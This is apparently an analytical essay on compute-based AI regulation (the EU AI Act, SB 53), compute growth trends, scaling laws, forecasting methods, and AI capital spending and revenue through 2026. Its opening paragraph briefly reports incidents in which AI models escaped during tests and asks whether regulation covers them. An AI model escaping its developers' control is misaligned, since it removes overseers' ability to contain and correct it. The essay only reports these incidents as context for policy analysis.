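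Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories to the Code agree to decide whether to continue developing a model, as well as whether to release it, but signing is voluntary. If the exemption holds, the EU's compute threshold may identify a dangerous model months before release while the duties that would make testing it safer do not yet apply.

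### Arguments for and against counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter. Researchers have found that models make smaller prediction errors as training compute increases, in regular relationships called scaling laws. Smaller errors usually come with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People will also rely on it more, which makes its mistakes more harmful.

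Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. Cloud companies can verify the figure without revealing how the model works. A developer who tries to stay under the threshold by training with less compute will generally end up with a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

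Training compute is harder to measure for outsiders than for regulators who can demand the figure from developers. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not tell whether another 22 were above that threshold. When developers publish too little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In a check against known cases, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

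The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that it is a crude proxy but say Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They think exceeding a threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and that tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs.

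This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers can show that they are harmless, but less well for dangerous models below it. Those models reach the second stage only if the Commission notices them and designates them individually, and the threshold was supposed to save regulators from having to search for them.

As training becomes more efficient, more models below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can match the performance of models above it. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At those rates, another developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP within 5 to 15 months of its release.

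Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, although fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total compute. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Act counts the fine-tuning, but the total rises only to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, below the threshold of 10²⁵. But the model may now perform like one trained with at least 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 1% figure is from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into this later stage, so counting it now matters more.

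The threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they perform better when they have more time. Two copies of one model have the same training compute even if one works a hundred times as long on each problem. Epoch would not estimate the training compute of such models from their scores, because the extra compute during use disrupts the usual relationship between scores and training compute. This also weakens the case for using training compute to predict capability.

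### How long a fixed line separates the frontier

Even if compute were a perfect measure, growth would soon change which models a fixed threshold covers. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, models trained with 1/*k* of the frontier's compute reach the threshold log *k* / log *g* years after frontier models do. Heim and Koessler estimate that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, and Epoch estimates 4.6-fold.

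| Compute compared with the largest models | Delay at 4× a year | Delay at 4.6× a year | Delay at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 20 months | 18 months | 17 months |
| One-hundredth | 40 months | 36 months | 34 months |
| One-thousandth | 60 months | 54 months | 52 months |

A fixed threshold therefore covers only models close to the frontier for the first year and a half or so. After three years, it also covers models trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute. Actual growth has been similar. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the EU's threshold, to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. The increase from GPT-4 corresponds to almost fivefold growth a year.

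When the EU agreed on the Act, few companies could train models this large. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still attributed the models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies". In May 2025, Epoch forecast the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. Its median scenario has about 10 such models by the start of 2026, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from about 60 if investment stalls to about 500 if it booms.

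A second forecast from 2025 gives a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch's median scenario implies roughly 140 models above 10²⁶ by then, near the top of that range. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Epoch also warns that its counts miss many models well below the frontier, and it does not separately count later versions built on the same training run.

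If 36 evaluators had to cover 200 models, each would have more than five. The work would grow somewhat more slowly than the number of models, since a company with several similar models can reuse much of its assessment. But Epoch concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold will need to either expand their capacity or adjust the threshold over time.

It is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Cheaper training makes models below the threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper computing also brings smaller companies within its scope, and experience may show that models just above it are fairly safe, which are both reasons to raise it.

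How regulators should revise the threshold depends on its purpose. Suppose they set it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations and revise it three years later. They would have to raise it to about 10²⁷ to keep it equally close to a frontier whose training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, but lower it to about 4 × 10²³ to keep it at the same level of capability if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. These figures differ by a factor of about 2,600. The Act supports both revisions, because it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day but also requires the Commission to take better algorithms into account.

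A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But a developer could then cease to be covered because a competitor had trained a model with more compute, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter and add other measures, such as capability tests or numbers of users, as scaling laws become less reliable.

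### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, this threshold, ten times the EU's, delays the same problem by 18 months. The law also limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This keeps small companies out even as computing gets cheaper, but it could exempt a small company with a very capable model.

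Large developers in California have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe how they assess catastrophic risks. As in the EU, they largely choose their own methods and thresholds. California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million.

Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors could check whether a company follows its own risk procedures, regardless of how much compute its models used. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

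## OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and the forecasts built on compute

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast training compute grows. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known early estimate, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Some readers took the trend as evidence that very powerful AI was near, and others calculated how soon the growth would have to stop.

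### What OpenAI counted

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots 15 systems, from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, to the 2017 programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

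OpenAI estimated training compute by counting the operations from the network's design where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of processors by the training time and their assumed speed, usually a third of their top speed. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards for five or six days. The estimates for this training were 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by the first method and 0.0058 by the second. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 320,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months.

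OpenAI aimed for figures accurate to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size at one end of the line adds or removes fewer than two of the 18 doublings, so it hardly changes the slope. The choice of systems matters much more. OpenAI put the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in a separate list of important results that had needed little compute. The transformer's training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/21,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. The trend line therefore describes the projects that used the most compute each year, which were not always the most important ones.

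The period was also unusual because compute started from a low base. Until 2014, most researchers trained models on one to eight graphics processors. By 2016, the largest projects used 10 to 100, and after that new training methods and purpose-built chips let them use many more. Researchers who start with two graphics cards can multiply their compute quickly because adding the first few cards costs little.

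OpenAI knew that cost would eventually stop the growth, and wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. But it believed the hardware for the largest runs still cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It therefore warned against assuming the growth would stop soon.

### When the money would run out

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long the trend could continue before training runs became unaffordable. The compute used in the largest run was rising about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of a run rose almost as fast as the compute it used. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million. He assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research in a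 year, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases. Carey allowed 1.1 to 1.4 years for each, but his formula makes the small error of treating the number of years per tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, so companies would reach their limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years, in 2022, and the government would reach its own by early 2024. If special hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, by contrast, told a congressional committee that he expected five more years of growth from existing hardware technologies alone.

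Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with newer prices. At Google's advertised rates, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the trend had continued, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days and cost about $450 million. Lohn and Musser expected US GDP to be roughly $26 trillion by the middle of 2026, which is 58,000 times the cost of that run. Growth of that size takes about 16 doublings, or four and a half years at 3.4 months each, so by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than the annual US GDP. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

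They also expected chips to run out. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would postpone this by only a year.

Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* questioned the optimistic reading on different grounds. If compute had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had contributed less to AI progress than they thought. Similarly, drug companies' research budgets have grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady, which observers usually treat as bad news. On this view, discovering a steep compute trend was a reason to expect less from AI once the growth slowed.

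### What happened to the trend

The 3.4-month doubling ended at about the time OpenAI reported it. Extending the trend to 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, gives a training run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days, according to Lohn and Musser. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, less than twice as much as AlphaGo Zero almost three years earlier.

Growth then picked up again at a slower rate. The New York Times put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations, as Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, reports. The doubling time depends heavily on which two systems one compares:

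| From | To | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 320,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | 2-fold | 32 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 3,200-fold | about 6.5 months |

If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero until October 2026, the largest training run would have reached about 6 × 10³² FLOP, about 600,000 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

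In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explained much of the difference with a larger set of 123 systems. Compute for ordinary projects had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015, companies with much bigger budgets began a separate series of very large projects with AlphaGo. These projects used around a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones, but their compute doubled only every 9.9 months. OpenAI had drawn one line from the small projects of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017, and that line was steeper than either trend because it included the one-time jump between them.

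When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to their own data for the same years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI had not miscounted. They were unsure of their explanation because they had fewer than twenty large projects and had chosen them partly by intuition.

Later data support continued growth at about the slower rate. Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.9 months. For the period after February 2022 alone, it estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, or doubling times from about 20 months down to 3.4 months. Those two years of data were therefore compatible with both the slow growth before 2010 and OpenAI's original rate. In *Trends in AI*, in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest language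 models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the original trend could not last. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaflop/s-day, the GPT-6 Astra run would have cost about $5 billion, not $26 trillion. But Lohn and Musser also thought that a general slowdown might already have begun and that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and compute has kept growing exponentially in the nearly five years since. Their shorter-range estimate was much better. They calculated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's estimate for the real GPT-4 is about half that.

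Exponential growth must end, but it is hard to predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of energy forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it continued. For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid scaling began in 2019, this rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. The same rule would have given OpenAI's six-year-old trend an even chance of lasting until 2024, but that trend was already over. Carey's cost calculation was more informative because he knew what was driving the trend and roughly how much people could afford to spend on it.

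### Why more compute buys smaller gains

Compute measures what goes into a model. Scaling laws relate it to the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant and α was about 0.05 for language models. With that exponent, doubling the compute reduces the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase reduces it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Each further reduction of the same percentage requires multiplying the compute by the same factor again, so exponential growth in compute produces steady progress in prediction. Fivefold growth a year, for example, lowers the loss by only about 8% a year.

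In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use this loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics (summarised in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

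More compute probably cannot explain that acceleration. If the exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's test data, a fall from 0.88 to 0.72 in one year would require roughly 50 times as much compute, but training compute grows about fivefold a year. The exponent may differ for this data, which comes from OpenAI's own code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better training methods caused much of the fall.

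Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but leaves out reinforcement learning, when it later learns to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports this with Anthropic's own data. The Japanese site oaoage lists some of the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

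| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ranking models by total training compute has similar problems. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, on the news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall because researchers also use it for experiments, which all of these trend lines exclude.

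Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's total. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, the most dangerous abilities may still appear first in runs large enough to monitor.

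### The falling cost of a given score

Lohn and Musser report that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year. This was small compared with the 300,000-fold increase in the compute developers used. Algorithmic efficiency for language models has more recently improved 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so algorithms contribute a much larger part of progress. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined effect is the same as using 15 times the compute with unchanged methods.

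The cost of using a trained model has fallen even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as a faster fall than for any other transformative technology. Cheaper chips explain little of it, since computing power per dollar has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The remaining factor of nearly nine must come mostly from other sources, such as smaller models and more efficient software.

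Falling prices can spread a hazard even if the best AI models stop improving. If the price of a task falls 13-fold each year, a task that costs $1,000 with a new model costs about $77 a year later and $6 after two years. A criminal group that could afford one attempt at the start could then afford about 170. In SaferAI's cyber model, that would raise the number of attempts per attacker, even though the AI model's benchmark score had not changed.

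### Forecasting from the brain

Some forecasters have used the human brain to estimate how much compute very powerful AI would need. Carey's 2018 article included an early estimate of this kind. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain had a median of 10¹⁸ operations a second, so simulating 18 years of childhood would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the growth rate of the time, the largest training run would have passed that level within three and a half years. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than anyone could afford for decades.

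In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the analysis of OpenAI's loss figures, turned this approach into a full forecast while at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked. Her "biological anchors" report estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra began with several guesses, called anchors, about the compute required. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the computation of all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The others were estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's power with existing methods. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them to get a probability for each level of required compute.

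Cotra then estimated how much compute developers could afford in each future year. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides this estimate into the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the chance that developers could afford the required compute by then. This chance reached 50% in about 2050.

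Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is a poor guide to the amount AI will need. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a brain comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that the anchors were more useful for bounding AI's arrival date than for pinpointing it.

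Results from later models support Yudkowsky's criticism of using any single anchor. GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute of Cotra's lowest anchor, and GPT-6 Astra passed Carey's figure for a simulated childhood. Neither model suddenly learned everything an 18-year-old can. But Cotra had given her lowest anchor little weight, and her higher anchors remain untested.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that she now required only AI that could automate AI research, because it could then speed up the remaining work.

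Her assumptions about progress after 2025 also look too slow so far:

| Yearly growth | Cotra's 2020 assumption | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold |

The estimates for spending and compute per dollar are Epoch AI's. Cotra was nearly right about prices but expected spending and algorithmic efficiency to grow much more slowly than they have. Her three rates multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year, so a thousandfold increase would take nearly eight years. With the recent estimates and a threefold annual gain from algorithms, it takes about two and a half. If the rest of her model is sound, her original date looks too late, but we can't judge from faster growth whether her anchors were right.

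### Physical limits to 2030

In a 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by the end of the decade if developers were willing to pay for it. It considered four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 200 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 900 |
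| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ | 30,000 |

These are central estimates with wide ranges. Power is the tightest constraint, because a run of this size needs several gigawatts and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. Latency is the delay as data pass through a network's layers and between chips. Training's many steps must happen in order, so past a certain point adding chips no longer makes a run faster. Lohn and Musser had thought that these delays in moving data between processors were arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

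The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) also judged large increases in compute possible within expected cost and hardware limits. It projected a rise to about a million times GPT-4's compute, counting the gains from better algorithms. Epoch's power limit is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute without those gains, so the two figures agree if algorithms contribute another factor of 100.

Training runs in 2026 are still far below these limits. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, nine months of training would use about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 14 times as much as the GPT-6 Astra run. Meta expects to have a data centre more than twice as large by January 2028. Developers could therefore train much larger models with hardware that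 exists or is under construction, although they also need those chips for experiments and for serving customers.

The length of training runs also limits growth. Epoch AI found that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. It expected the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If training compute grows fivefold a year while runs get 1.4 times longer, the computing power in use at any moment grows about 3.6-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity grows at a similar rate, 3.3-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep up fivefold growth only by giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips each year.

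If the largest training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, they will reach Epoch's power limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030. If they grow only as fast as total capacity has, they will reach it about a year later. The computing power of newly sold chips now grows 2.5-fold a year, and if the largest runs grew at that rate, they would reach the limit in 2032. If budgets stopped rising, growth would depend on cheaper chips alone, and compute would double roughly every 20 months, as it did before 2010.

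## Extrapolating AI investment and revenue

Training runs can keep growing only while someone pays for the chips, so forecasts of compute depend on forecasts of investment and revenue. A few large technology companies build most of the data centres. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from them and try to earn the cost back from customers. Spending and revenue both grew very fast until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue stopped rising and AI shares fell.

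### Capital spending

Capital expenditure is a company's spending on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had capital expenditure of about $250 billion in 2024. They expect to spend nearly three times as much in 2026, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the forecasts for 2026 made at the start of the year with those made in October.

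| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. That brings the total for all five companies to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

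Growth from $250 billion to about $730 billion in two years is 71% a year, or a doubling every 15 or 16 months. The largest training runs have grown much faster, about fivefold a year, partly because compute became cheaper and partly because a growing share of the money went to the biggest runs.

The four companies used to pay for their data centres easily out of what they earned. Their free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 but only $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Fitzgerald and several banks expect capital spending of about $1 trillion in 2027. That would take another $270 billion, more than four times their latest free cash flow, so they will have to earn much more or borrow.

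Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed that sum to data centres, leases and energy. Because these contracts run for many years, they make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they give little indication of how fast spending will grow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

AI companies usually publicise their annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales up a short recent period to a full year. Anthropic takes the fees for usage over the past 28 days, multiplies them by 13, and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. By this measure it was earning about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue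 Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes the later figures from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The doubling time depends heavily on the months one chooses:

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to end of July 2026 | $9 billion to $65 billion | 2.5 months |
| End of July to end of September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 16 months |
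| End of September to end of October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 5 months |

A forecaster who extended the first row would have expected about $150 billion by the end of October, nearly twice the actual figure.

Revenue under standard accounting rules is less sensitive to a single good month, but its growth slowed too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter was another $17 billion. Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The first rate would multiply revenue by 35 over a year, and the second by 4.6. Anthropic warned investors that its run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

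OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024, $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

### An apparent acceleration

In the spring of 2026 these figures seemed to be speeding up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers revenue the measure of AI progress that is hardest to game, because customers have to spend real money. Revenue also pays for more compute.

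Rising growth rates suggest superexponential growth, but Todd gave a simpler explanation. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster, even though neither company had to speed up. In this invented example, company A always grows 3.5-fold a year and company B always grows tenfold:

| Year | A | B | Total | Growth of the total |
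|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
| 1 | $35 billion | $10 billion | $45 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $123 billion | $100 billion | $223 billion | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,429 billion | 6.4-fold |

Todd therefore asked what would happen once Anthropic earned most of the money. It might keep growing tenfold, which would be a real acceleration for the industry, or it might slow to OpenAI's pace because it had no more customers to win from OpenAI. He doubted that Anthropic could sustain its pace from the first three months of 2026, when its revenue tripled, because there was not enough compute to serve so many customers.

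The figures since then suggest that growth has slowed. Anthropic's third-quarter growth, 4.6-fold on a yearly basis, is much closer to OpenAI's old rate than to Anthropic's own. But it is slow only compared with the exceptional growth of the spring. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $29 billion at the start of 2026 and about $131 billion at the end of October. Even with no growth in November and December, that total would have risen 4.5-fold in 2026, almost as much as Todd calculated for 2025.

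### The missing $20 billion

On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the two figures used different ways of counting sales through cloud companies, and OpenAI had not lost any customers. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure counted them in full because investors wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

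Both methods are legal, but a forecaster who mixes them gets a false trend. Growth from $20 billion in January to $70 billion in September implies a doubling time of five months, while growth to $50 billion implies almost seven. If these trends continue to the end of 2027, revenue reaches $565 billion under the first and $230 billion under the second. The definition of revenue can thus change the forecast by a factor of 2.5, even though revenue may be harder to game than a benchmark.

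OpenAI's revenue growth later plateaued. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the company had expected its annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would have required 40% growth in a single quarter. At the end of November, its run rate was about 20% below its internal expectations for that point. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this partly to a new model that early testers disliked and partly to competition. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

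Prices are falling, so revenue, which is price multiplied by use, can stay flat while use grows. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts, although customers used its models more. For estimating risk, the amount of use often matters more than revenue.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors reacted quickly to the corrected figure, and AI shares fell on 8 October (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). At the end of the month, Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after announcing its results (InternetUA, 2026, *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу*). On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 together lost more than $1 trillion. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9% that day, its biggest fall since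 June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On 4 December, after news of OpenAI's plateau, the chip designer Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%.

Share prices fell partly for reasons other than AI. Alphabet's advertising and Amazon's online shops, which help pay for the data centres, were growing more slowly, and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel added to the fall on 30 October. Investors were still willing to buy shares in some AI companies. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share offering ever. On 4 December its shares stood 45% above the offer price. Share prices reflect expected profits, which competition can keep low even when a technology becomes very capable.

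### When spending would outgrow the economy

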